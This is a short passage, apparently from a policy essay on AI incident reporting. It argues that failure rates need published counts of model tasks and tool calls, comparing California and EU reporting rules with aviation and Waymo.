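Even an exact copy of NASA's system would not give a failure rate. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports under the EU code include much more, such as the chain of events and the root cause, but the Future of Life Institute's list of the details does not include the number of tasks the model had carried out. Aviation gets the equivalent figure from separate counts of flights. AI developers could provide theirs by publishing the number of tasks and tool calls for each model version, as Waymo publishes its miles.
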